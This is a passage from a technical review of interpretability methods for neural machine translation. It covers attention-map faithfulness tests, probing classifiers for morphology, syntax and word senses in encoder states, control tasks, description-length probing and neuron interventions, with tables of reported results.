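| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention map, encoder | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value-zeroing map, encoder | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Integrated-gradients map, encoder | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Attention map, cross-attention | 25.6 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Value-zeroing map, cross-attention | 24.7 | 26.3 | 42.9 |
| Integrated-gradients map, cross-attention | 28.5 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's vector changes. Integrated gradients tracks how the output responds as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real sentence. All of these maps helped translation in the encoder, but most combinations of method and map made it worse in cross-attention.

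The gains in the encoder are so large partly because the student received maps computed from the source and the human translation, even during testing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. A map may, for example, reveal the order of the translation's words before the student has produced any of them. In the encoder, this information is available to the whole sentence at once. In cross-attention, however, each column of the map belongs to a fixed position in the human translation. The researchers suspect that once the student chooses a different word or order, the remaining columns no longer match its output.

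The student needs meaningful maps to benefit. With random maps in the encoder, the German–English score fell from 25.8 to 23.0, and with nearly diagonal maps it fell to 21.6. But a meaningful map can still have nothing to do with the teacher's computation. In an earlier experiment, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, inserted maps that marked source and target tokens with the same part of speech, which don't explain any model. These maps raised French–English BLEU from 28.8 to 43.5, while attention maps raised it to 40.0. Part-of-speech maps also did better for Spanish–Italian, at 40.6 against 36.7, but attention maps did better for German–English and English–Danish.

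The 2026 study also includes a more direct test of faithfulness, in which the student has to imitate the teacher. The researchers replaced the human translations with the teacher's own, computed the maps from those, and measured how well the student reproduced the teacher's translations. For German–English, BLEU rose from 54.6 without maps to 75.4 with attention maps and 74.2 with value-zeroing maps. But the maps still depend on the output that the student has to predict, so they can help by revealing part of the answer.

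Usefulness to a student is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness. The same map helped or harmed the student depending on where it was inserted, which has no bearing on whether the map reflects the teacher's computation. The researchers' analysis suggests that the most useful maps were those whose main links a transformer could most easily reproduce. They trained another transformer to reconstruct the maps and checked how often it found the three most important source tokens for each target token. This rate had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU scores.

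Even a faithful attention map may be unhelpful. In mBART, one of the two teachers, attention put the most weight on the last source token for every target token. For German–English, adding these maps to the student's encoder attention lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0. If the last token in mBART works like the end marker in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model, the weight on it may correctly indicate reliance on the prefix, but that doesn't help the student because it doesn't show which source words matter.

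### What a heatmap allows a reader to say

For one output word, such as "accessible", a heatmap directly supports only a statement about the weights. Stronger statements need further evidence:

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The encoder state for *verfügbar* had the largest weight. | The heatmap, for a stated head and layer or a stated average |
| That state contributed the most to the attention output. | The lengths of the weighted vectors |
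| The output depended on that weight. | A test that changes the weight |
| The output depended on the word *verfügbar*. | A test that changes the source word, because other encoder states may also contain information about it |
| The output depended mainly on the English so far. | A comparison of the source's contribution with the prefix's |

Without these tests, attention weights are a better guide for content words than for function words. In Moradi and colleagues' recurrent system, removing the largest weight changed 85% of content words but only 48% of function words. For a noun or a number, then, the source word with the largest weight is a reasonable first guess at what the output depended on.

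Attention weights are an especially poor guide to why the model outputs the marker that ends a translation. In 94% of cases, the model still produced the marker under at least one kind of counterfactual attention weights. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the decoder relies on units that track the length of the output. The decoder states are therefore a better place than the attention heatmap to look for why a translation stopped too early.

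## What probing classifiers find about morphology and syntax in encoder states

Researchers train probing classifiers to find out what an encoder state contains, which attention weights don't reveal. A probing classifier is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label from the state. The labels usually concern parts of speech, morphology (features that show in a word's form, such as tense, number and gender) or syntax (how words combine into phrases and sentences).

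### Training and comparing classifiers

The experiments follow the same steps:

1. Train a translation system on sentence pairs, then freeze it so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Run the encoder on sentences with linguistic labels and save the state for each word.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the states.
4. Measure its accuracy on new sentences and compare it with baselines.

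The simplest probing classifier is linear, p = softmax(Ah + b), where h is the encoder state. Training changes only A and b. With 500 numbers per state and 45 parts of speech, A has 22,500 entries. Some researchers add a hidden layer between the state and the label, which lets the classifier find more complicated patterns but also makes it more able to learn the task by itself.

An accuracy of 90% may be impressive or trivial, depending on the labels. Each baseline tests a different innocent explanation for a high score:

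| Baseline | Innocent explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The most frequent label overall | One label is very common. |
| The most frequent label of each word | The word itself is enough to guess the label. |
| The same network with random, untrained parameters | Any network that mixes neighbouring words would do as well. |
| An autoencoder, the same network trained to reproduce its input | Any training on sentences would do as well. |

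### Voice, tense and parse trees

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, first tested whether a classifier could tell active from passive sentences using the encoder's output. Their English–French system had no attention, so the encoder compressed each sentence into a vector of 1,000 numbers. They computed this vector for 10,000 new English sentences, trained a linear classifier on 9,000 and tested it on the rest. It identified the voice correctly in 92.8% of cases, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". With vectors from an autoencoder, the classifier reached only 82.7%.

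The autoencoder copied its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 89, so its vector must have contained nearly everything about the sentence, including its voice. As Shi and colleagues point out, one could decode the sentence from the vector and parse it. A probing classifier's score therefore measures how easily the classifier can extract a label from a vector, and a low score doesn't mean the information is absent.

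They then compared five encoders: two from translation systems (into French and German), one from an autoencoder, one from an autoencoder for English with scrambled word order, and one from a neural parser, which turns a sentence into a tree of its constituents. Classifiers predicted voice and tense with about 95% accuracy from the translation and parser encoders, but did no better with the autoencoders than always guessing the most frequent label. The translation encoders also did much better than the autoencoders on parts of speech, on the smallest constituent around each word, and on the sentence's main constituents in order, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

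In the two-layer encoders, parts of speech and small constituents were easier to predict from the lower layer, and tense from the upper one. For voice and tense, the best 10 of the 1,000 numbers in a vector were nearly as useful as all of them. For parts of speech in the translation encoders, 10 numbers were much less useful than the whole vector, so part-of-speech information was more spread out.

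To test for more than single labels, Shi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to produce whole parse trees. They scored the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of correct constituents the decoder found. They also counted the insertions, deletions and label changes needed to turn each tree into the correct one.

| Source of the encoder | F1 | Sentences included in F1, of 2,416 | Changes needed per tree | F1 on the same 569 sentences |
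|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | 79.3 | 1,093 | 17.8 | 86.6 |
| English–German translation | 80.3 | 974 | 17.1 | 85.4 |
| Autoencoder | 59.4 | 796 | 31.3 | 70.9 |
| Autoencoder, scrambled English | 46.6 | 818 | 34.4 | 58.7 |
| Parser | 89.6 | 2,362 | 11.5 | 93.8 |

F1 can be computed only when the tree has as many leaves as the sentence has words, which rules out more than half of the sentences for every encoder except the parser's. The 569 sentences for which all five decoders met this requirement averaged 12.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the whole test set. Without attention, long sentences were hard to reconstruct. The translation encoders are also far ahead of the autoencoders on the number of changes, which covers nearly every sentence, so the choice of sentences doesn't explain the gap.

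The trees from the translation encoders were often correct in overall structure but contained errors in the details. In one sentence, the decoder labeled "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, so it missed a prepositional phrase. Mistakes of this kind were over 16 times as frequent in the English–French encoder's trees as in the parser's, while most other kinds were at most about twice as frequent.

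The new decoder was a large network and could have learned much of English grammar from the roughly 8 million parsed sentences it was trained on. Shi and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the differences between encoders, not on the F1 scores alone. The same decoder design and training data produced much worse trees from the autoencoder's vectors.

### Parts of speech and word forms

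Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, studied systems with attention, trained on TED talks. They compared encoders that use one learned embedding per word with encoders that compute each word's vector from its letters. Their classifier had one hidden layer. These are its accuracies for parts of speech, with labels from automatic taggers:

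| Translation | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, letters | BLEU, words | BLEU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 89.6% | 95.4% | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Arabic–Hebrew | 88.3% | 94.7% | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| German–English | 93.5% | 94.6% | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| French–English | 94.6% | 95.6% | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Czech–English | 75.7% | 79.1% | 23.2 | 25.4 |

Representing words by their letters instead of by word embeddings helped most with rare words. On human-labeled Arabic text, it raised the classifier's accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points for words not in the training data. Arabic attaches the definite article to the noun as the prefix *al-*. The classifier often mistook a noun with the article for one without it when given word embeddings, but hardly ever when the representations were built from letters. Some of the gain may therefore come directly from the spelling rather than from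 what the encoder learned by translating.

The first of the two encoder layers gave higher accuracy than either the word vectors or the second layer. Yet adding the second layer improved translation, by 1.1 BLEU for the word-based Arabic–Hebrew system. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers represent more of their meaning.

They also analyzed decoder states, and later published a corrected version of those results. To compare the two parts of the network, they predicted the parts of speech of Arabic words from the encoder of an Arabic–English system and from the decoder of an English–Arabic one:

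| | Encoder states | Decoder states |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Without attention | 74.1% | 85.5% |

In the corrected version, encoder and decoder states are about equally informative when the system has attention. Accuracy for decoder states fell slightly without attention, although Belinkov and colleagues had expected attention to make these states less informative about the current word by tying them to the source sentence.

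Encoder states became much less informative without attention, probably because the decoder then receives only the final encoder state. As long as that state covers the sentence, training does little to make the state at each word describe that word. If this explanation is right, the word-level results of Shi and colleagues, whose systems had no attention, may underestimate what the states of an ordinary translation encoder contain.

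### Syntactic relations in the higher layers

In a later, larger study, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) used linear classifiers and recurrent encoders with up to four layers, and added tests of syntax. When the encoder split a word into fragments, they used the state of the last fragment. This worked better than averaging the states of all the word's fragments, scoring 78.6% against 76.4% on Czech morphological tags.

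A morphological tag combines all the features of a word, for example "noun, genitive, plural", so a language can have hundreds of tags. For syntax, the classifier received the states of two words already known to have a dependency relation and predicted the type of relation, such as subject or object.

| Label and method | German | Czech | Russian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological tag, most frequent tag of each word | 68.3% | 70.4% | 74.8% | 84.7% |
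| Morphological tag, translation encoder | 80.5% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 88.2% |
| Morphological tag, encoder trained for tagging | 89.6% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.8% |
| Syntactic relation, most frequent type for the words | 69.0% | 68.6% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Syntactic relation, translation encoder | 91.5% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

The margin over the baseline is especially large for syntactic relations. But the classifier was given each pair of related words, so these figures don't measure whether it could find the pairs by itself. In "the government signed an agreement", for example, it was given "signed" and "agreement" and only had to identify "agreement" as the object of "signed".

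Belinkov and colleagues again found that morphology was easiest to predict from the first layer. Accuracy on syntactic relations mostly rose with each layer up to the fourth. Combining all the layers worked best for both, so neither kind of information is confined to one layer.

The higher layers helped most with relations between distant words. In the lower layers, accuracy was up to 25% lower for distant pairs than for neighbouring ones, while in the higher layers the drop was less than 5%. The higher layers improved accuracy a lot for dependent clauses and appositions, but only a little for articles and auxiliary verbs, which usually stand close to the word they belong to.

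Belinkov and colleagues repeated the test on networks with random parameters to check whether stacking recurrent layers would produce this pattern in any network, since each layer mixes in more context. Accuracy rose from the word embeddings to the first random layer but fell sharply in the layers above it. The trained translation encoders also outperformed an autoencoder, with about 88% accuracy against 80% in the fourth layer. Both training and the translation task therefore contribute to the result.

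Classifiers predicted morphological tags most accurately from encoders that read the sentence letter by letter, but they predicted syntactic relations better from encoders that read word fragments. Adding a layer to the letter-based encoders narrowed or closed the gap in syntax, probably because these encoders first have to assemble letters into words.

### The influence of the target language

In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues trained systems to translate the same Arabic sentences into English, German or Hebrew. Arabic parts of speech and morphology were easiest to predict from the encoder states when the target was English, which has the simplest morphology of the three, and hardest when it was Hebrew, whose morphology resembles that of Arabic. An encoder might be expected to show the opposite pattern, representing more grammar when the target language requires it. They suggest that an encoder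 learns more about words when its system translates well, and that the Arabic–English system translated better than the others.

The target language seems to have very little effect on how well encoder states capture syntax. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (Chang and Rafferty, 2020) tested models that translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, using about 11 million sentences from the United Nations, and compared them with an English autoencoder. Chang and Rafferty used each encoder state to predict the word's part of speech and the labels of the three smallest constituents around it. In "they set up a new network", for example, "network" is a noun inside a noun phrase, which is inside a verb phrase, which is inside the sentence.

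In predicting constituent labels, all five translation encoders beat a baseline that uses only the current word, and their accuracies were within 2 percentage points of one another. The same labels were easy or hard for all five. Translation quality varied far more, from a BLEU score of 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. BLEU scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but such small differences in syntactic accuracy could hardly explain a gap this large.

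For parts of speech, however, all the encoders scored slightly below the baseline. The apparent conflict with earlier studies may arise because Chang and Rafferty used only the top layer of encoders that read from left to right. In the other studies, the lower layers were better for parts of speech.

Chang and Rafferty also examined the 50 sentences with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest. Sixteen of the worst sentences, but none of the best, omitted words that would have revealed their structure, as in "he pronounced the homework finished", which leaves out "was". Infinitives, which "to" makes easy to recognize, occurred in 26 of the best sentences and 5 of the worst. They conclude that the encoders rely on explicit cues. But the worst sentences averaged 21.7 words and the best 9.3, so length could account for part of the difference. Some labels were also impossible to predict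 with certainty because the encoder had not yet read the rest of the sentence.

In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) question whether encoders learn morphology as generally as the earlier results suggest. They trained systems on the same 1.3 million French sentences with Italian, German or English translations. They then trained separate classifiers for verb tense and for the number and gender of nouns and adjectives, instead of predicting complete morphological tags.

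Bisazza and Tump found a serious problem with the usual probing procedure. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so a classifier that memorizes the word's label in training will also get it right in the test. When they divided the vocabulary at random into two linguistically meaningless groups, a linear classifier predicted a word's group from its embedding with 86% accuracy, and one with a hidden layer reached 98%. To keep memorization from inflating their results, they trained the classifiers on one half of the vocabulary and tested them on the other.

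With this precaution, the word embeddings did no better than always guessing the most frequent label for any of the three features, while the encoder states from the top layer did clearly better for all of them. So the encoder seems to derive tense, number and gender from the context instead of storing them with each word. French makes this possible because articles and adjectives often show the gender and number of a noun.

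Tense and number were about equally easy to predict for all three target languages. Gender depended strongly on the target:

- Italian, whose nouns often have the same gender as their French counterparts, gave the highest accuracy.
- German, which has gender but often a different one, came second. French *pomme* ("apple") is feminine, while German *Apfel* is masculine.
- English, which has no gender on nouns, gave the lowest accuracy.

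This could have been because French and Italian are closely related. Bisazza and Tump therefore put every gender-marked word in the Italian translations into its masculine form and trained a new system. Translation scores rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2 BLEU, but French gender became much harder to predict. Gender marking in the target language had therefore caused the encoder to represent gender, and this experiment is stronger evidence for that than a comparison between languages. Bisazza and Tump call the encoder "lazy" because it seems to learn a feature only to the extent that the feature carries over to the translation.

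When one system translated into all three languages, average probing accuracy for gender rose from 68% to 77%. Translation quality fell slightly, so better translation can't explain the gain. Bisazza and Tump also doubt the earlier finding that an easy target language helps the encoder learn morphology, because it was based on small differences and on tags that combine all the morphological features.

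Language models can learn much the same grammar without any translations. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, a survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), found that parts of speech were much easier to predict from translation encoders than from autoencoders, but that translation encoders and language models differed little. In one comparison with similar amounts of training data, language models were better. So the target language's grammar mostly affects features such as gender, and many tasks that involve more than copying the input may be enough for an encoder to learn about parts of speech.

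### Random labels as a control

The random groups in the French experiment illustrate the main objection to probing. If a classifier can learn labels that have no linguistic meaning, its success with real labels may also come from its own training rather than from linguistic information in the encoder states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this observation into a general test.

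Hewitt and Liang (2019) created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Network" might be an adverb and "the" a plural noun, in every sentence. Because the assignment is random, the classifier can learn it only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on the control task.

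They tested the method on ELMo, a recurrent language model, using English news text:

| Vectors | Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
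| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

All of these classifiers predicted the real labels about equally well. But the one with the large hidden layer was also very good at memorizing random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. A small hidden layer solved much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain these classifiers, but it didn't reliably help.

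Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second, but the second is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, being closer to the input, makes the word easier to recognize, and that the classifier then guesses the part of speech from the word.

Two papers criticize these controls. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the task trivial and unlike natural language, and that a pure memorizer solves it best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. The paper's method reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to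 the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a model's vectors can't contain information that helps with random labels.

### Measuring the effort behind a correct answer

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a different measure. Besides asking how many labels the classifier gets right, they ask how much effort it needs. Suppose one person has the encoder states and the labels, and another has only the states. The first person wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible, and may also send a classifier that predicts them. The cost is

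description length = bits for the classifier − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where the sum covers all the words. A label to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.95 costs only 0.07 bits. If the states have a simple relation to the labels, a simple classifier is enough and the total is small. Memorizing thousands of random labels takes a complicated classifier, which is expensive to send.

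The sender can also avoid sending the classifier. The sender first transmits a small block of labels without any prediction, which takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per label if there are 45 labels. The sender and receiver then train the same classifier on this block, use it to encode the next, larger block, and retrain it on everything sent so far. A regular pattern becomes clear after a few examples, so most of the labels take few bits.

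Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo, using a classifier with two large hidden layers. The results for the first method were:

| Vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousand bits, real labels | Thousand bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

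In layer 1, accuracy on the real and random labels differed by less than 6 points, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits to encode. With the vectors without context, classifiers predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones, yet the random labels still took more bits. The second method gave similar results. Description length also changed little between classifiers of different sizes, so researchers don't have to search for a suitably weak classifier.

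The two controls give different results for ELMo's layers. Real parts of speech have a shorter description in layer 1, but selectivity is higher in layer 2. It therefore remains debatable which layer is better for parts of speech, even for the same model and text.

### Applying these tests to translation encoders

Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, tested a language model, not a translation encoder, so their figures don't directly confirm or refute the translation results. But the translation studies include other controls, which support some of their findings better than others.

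Memorization is unlikely to explain the findings on French tense, number and gender. Bisazza and Tump tested their classifiers only on words that were not in the classifiers' training data, so a classifier that had only memorized the label of each word couldn't label them. They also obtained similar results with linear and non-linear classifiers.

The results for voice are also fairly reliable because the classifier was linear, received only one vector per sentence, and couldn't predict voice from the autoencoder's vectors. For syntactic relations, a linear classifier did better with the translation encoders' states than with those of the random networks or the autoencoder. It also beat a baseline that chose the most frequent relation for the words. Memorizing those relations alone can't explain the size of the margin over that baseline, although Belinkov and colleagues didn't keep the training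 and test vocabularies separate.

The evidence is weakest for parts of speech. The 2017 study by Belinkov and colleagues used a classifier with a hidden layer of about 500 units and dropout, much like the classifiers that memorized well on ELMo. A linear classifier showed similar trends at lower accuracies. In their later study, a linear classifier scored 4 to 6 points higher in German, English and French than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Part of that margin may come from new words, for which the baseline guesses but the encoder could use spelling.

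Lower layers may predict morphology better only because the word is easier to recognize near the input, a weakness shared by the comparison of ELMo's layers. Word recognition doesn't explain the results for syntactic relations, because accuracy rises in the higher layers, where words should be harder to recognize.

All of these experiments used recurrent encoders, so they don't establish where a transformer represents the same information. Self-attention weights provide limited evidence about transformers. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that when researchers built dependency trees from single attention heads in transformer translation encoders, the best head connected 38.9% of words correctly, barely more than the 35.1% of a simple baseline that uses no attention. The encoder states may still contain syntax that no single head's attention weights reveal.

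### Changing the states to test their use

None of these controls tests whether the decoder uses the information, and Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is therefore correlational.

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) altered individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the encoder state, to test how much they matter to translation. They trained 18 recurrent systems on United Nations texts and ranked neurons by how closely they behaved like neurons in separately trained systems, assuming that different systems learn similar important properties. They then set some neurons to zero before the decoder started. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3.

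If translation gets worse when the top neurons are removed, this shows that the decoder depends on those neurons, but not that it depends on grammar. Many of the top neurons responded to a word's position in the sentence or to its identity. In one of them, position accounted for 92% of the variation. Removing such neurons would damage a translation even if the decoder used no grammatical information.

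Changing one grammatical feature at a time is more informative. Bau and colleagues looked for the encoder neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word. They set these neurons to values typical of a different tense, number or gender, or to more extreme values, and checked the word in the new translation:

| Change, English–Spanish | Neurons changed | Success rate |
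|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

In the sentence "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", changing the tense neuron turned Spanish *apoyó* ("supported") into *apoya* ("supports") and left the rest of the translation the same. At the best success rate for tense, the changes lowered the overall BLEU score by about 2 points, so they altered tense without badly damaging the translation. In many of the failures, the altered word no longer corresponded to any word with a tense, which Bau and colleagues count as a partial success.

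The evidence is strongest for tense. Classifiers can predict it in systems from several laboratories, including for words they have not seen, and changing it in the encoder state usually changes the translation.

The decoder may still use number and gender despite the lower rates for these features. Bau and colleagues suspect that the information is spread over more neurons, although changing more than five didn't help. The gender test also differs from the one in French, because English nouns have no grammatical gender. To make "the interested parties" masculine in Spanish, the system had to replace *partes* with a different noun, *partidos*, which means political parties. A decoder that preserves the meaning should often keep the original noun.

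None of these tests altered information about syntactic relations, which produced some of the strongest probing results. A test could remove the information that distinguishes subjects from objects, confirm that a classifier can no longer tell them apart, and then check whether the decoder confuses who did what to whom. It should also measure the effect of removing an equal amount of unrelated information, since almost any large change to the states makes the translation worse.

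## Word meaning and ambiguity in encoder states

The English word "bank" is translated into French as *rive* when it means the side of a river and *banque* when it means a financial institution. Each meaning is a word sense, and choosing the right one in context is called word sense disambiguation. Both senses share one embedding, so a translation system needs the surrounding words to choose between them.

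When a system translates "she sat on the bank and watched the river" into French, the encoder could add information about "river" to the state for "bank", or the decoder could attend to the state for "river" while it chooses the noun for "bank". The French words already produced for "she sat on the" might also be enough, since they make a riverbank more likely than a financial institution.

### Semantic tags in lower and higher layers

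Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, began with a simpler task, semantic tagging, which labels each word with the class of meaning it has in context. In "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", "herself" is a pronoun both times, but it gets different semantic tags because it is reflexive in the first and emphatic in the second. Spanish uses *se* for the reflexive and *misma* for the emphatic.

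They trained four-layer recurrent encoders on 2 million English sentences from the United Nations, with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. A classifier with one hidden layer then predicted 66 semantic tags from the states of each layer. The results for the translation encoders are averages over the five target languages:

| Vectors | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | Semantic tags, bidirectional encoder | Semantic tags, English autoencoder |
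|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 87.9% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.2% |
| Layer 1 | 92.0% | 87.8% | 91.3% | 84.5% |
| Layer 2 | 91.7% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 83.2% |
| Layer 3 | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 82.9% |
| Layer 4 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% |

If each word is given its most frequent tag, 92.0% of part-of-speech tags and 82.0% of semantic tags are correct. Tags predicted from the encoder states were no more accurate than this baseline for parts of speech, but about 6 points more accurate for semantic tags. The encoder states therefore contain information about meaning that comes from the context.

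Belinkov and colleagues conclude that higher layers represent meaning better. The difference between layers 1 and 4 is small, though statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. Layer 1 improves on the word embeddings by 6.0 points, and layers 2 to 4 together add only 0.4.

The higher layers improved the tagging of discourse relations the most. In "Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad", the comma introduces an apposition, a second description of the same person. The classifier identified this from layer 4, but from layer 1 it tagged the comma as punctuation without meaning. Since these encoders process text from left to right, the classifier presumably identified the apposition from the words before the comma, such as "president". Layer 4 was also better for distinguishing an "and" that joins clauses from one that joins words. Tagging of noun classes, tense, quantifiers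 and comparisons improved too.

The main exception was words for possibility, necessity and negation, for which layer 1 gave better results. There are only a few such words ("must", "may", "not") and most are unambiguous, so a classifier can memorize them.

Errors in the labels may hide part of the higher layers' advantage. The researchers checked the first three cases of "and" that, according to the labels, the classifier got right from layer 1 and wrong from layer 4. In two of them, the label was wrong and the answer from layer 4 was correct.

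The choice of target language changed accuracy by only about half a point, apart from slightly lower results for Chinese. With 200,000 training sentences instead of 2 million, the differences grew to 1 or 2 points. Less training data may therefore explain why the same group had earlier found a stronger influence for parts of speech.

Semantic tags are too coarse to distinguish the senses of "bank", since both would presumably get the same tag. Other studies therefore test for individual senses.

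### Clusters of states for four words

If an encoder distinguishes senses, its states for the river sense of "bank" should lie close together and far from those for the financial sense. In *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Marvin and Koehn (2018) tested this with the English words "right", "like", "last" and "case". They labeled the senses by hand in 426 sentences and left out 16 unclear ones. They took the top-layer states from four English–French systems with one to four encoder layers.

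They reduced each state to two numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. One of their measures, the Dunn index, is the smallest distance between the centres of two clusters divided by the largest distance between two points in the same cluster. Higher values mean clearer clusters. Neither this index nor a similar one improved consistently with the number of layers.

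The two numbers might have left out the information about senses, so Marvin and Koehn also trained a linear classifier on the complete states. The second column follows from their sentence counts and gives the share of each word's most common sense:

| Word | Most common sense | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 28% | 44% | 63% | 56% | 44% |
| last | 94% | 84% | 100% | 95% | 84% |
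| like | 77% | 88% | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| case | 66% | 79% | 86% | 79% | 57% |

Marvin and Koehn suggest that encoders don't capture enough context to disambiguate words well, though they describe the study as preliminary. The results are too noisy to support even this tentative conclusion. Marvin and Koehn tested the classifier on a fifth of the sentences, or about 15 for "right", so the difference between 44% and 63% is about three sentences. The high scores for "last" are also no better than guessing its most common sense, while the low scores for "right" are well above the guessing rate.

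The choice of words is also a problem. "Like" is a verb in "I like the work" and a preposition in "like most people", so a classifier can separate these senses by part of speech alone.

### Attention stays on the ambiguous noun

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) avoided this problem in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* by testing only nouns. They used ContraWSD, a set of German sentences with ambiguous nouns such as *Schlange*, which can mean "snake" or "line". They trained a recurrent system and a transformer on 5.9 million German–English sentence pairs. In 6,330 test sentences, the recurrent system translated about 80% of the nouns correctly and the transformer about 86%, after a manual check of translations that the automatic scoring had missed.

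They expected cross-attention to shift to the context words when the system translated an ambiguous noun. Instead, they found the opposite:

| System | Weight on ambiguous nouns | Weight on all nouns | Weight on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Each figure is the average weight on a source word when the system produces its translation. The systems usually choose the right sense, which requires context. If the decoder takes its information mainly from the ambiguous noun's own state, that state must already contain the context. Tang and colleagues therefore infer that the encoder does most of the disambiguation. They also found that translations were more accurate when the weight on the noun was larger.

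This inference is plausible but has several weaknesses. In the recurrent system, 37% of the weight still falls on other words, and a small weight on "river" might be enough for the system to choose *rive*. The French words already produced might also determine the sense. And if the correct sense is the most common one, the system can get it right without using the context.

The way Tang and colleagues combined the transformer's attention heads is a further problem. They took the largest of the eight heads' weights on each source word. If one head puts 0.9 on the noun and another puts 0.9 on a context word, this method gives the noun a weight of 0.9, but the decoder could still get the noun's sense from the context word.

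An example from Tang and colleagues shows attention to context in the last layer. German *Stelle* can mean "job" or "location". When the transformer produced "job", the fifth decoder layer attended to *Stelle*, but the eighth and last layer also attended to *garantiert* ("guarantees") and *Leuten* ("people"), which help identify the sense. On average, the weight on ambiguous nouns peaked in the fifth layer and dropped clearly in the last. They interpret this as alignment in the lower layers followed by attention to related context.

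The link between large weights and accurate translations is also inconclusive. When the weight on the noun was below 0.3, the system often left the noun untranslated, so part of the link may come from omitted nouns rather than wrong senses.

### Classifying senses from embeddings and states

A year later, the same researchers tested the encoder states directly in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019). They trained a classifier with one hidden layer on two vectors, one for the German noun and one for a possible translation, to decide whether the translation matched the noun's sense in a given sentence. For *Schlange* in a sentence about waiting, the classifier should accept "line" and reject "snake".

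They used 50,792 noun–translation pairs for German–English and 43,268 for German–French, and set aside 5,000 of each for testing. The noun's vector was its embedding, its state in the top encoder layer, or the decoder state just before the system produced its translation:

| Vector for the noun | German–English, recurrent | German–English, transformer | German–French, recurrent | German–French, transformer |
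|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 63.1% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Encoder state | 94.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Decoder state | 97.5% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

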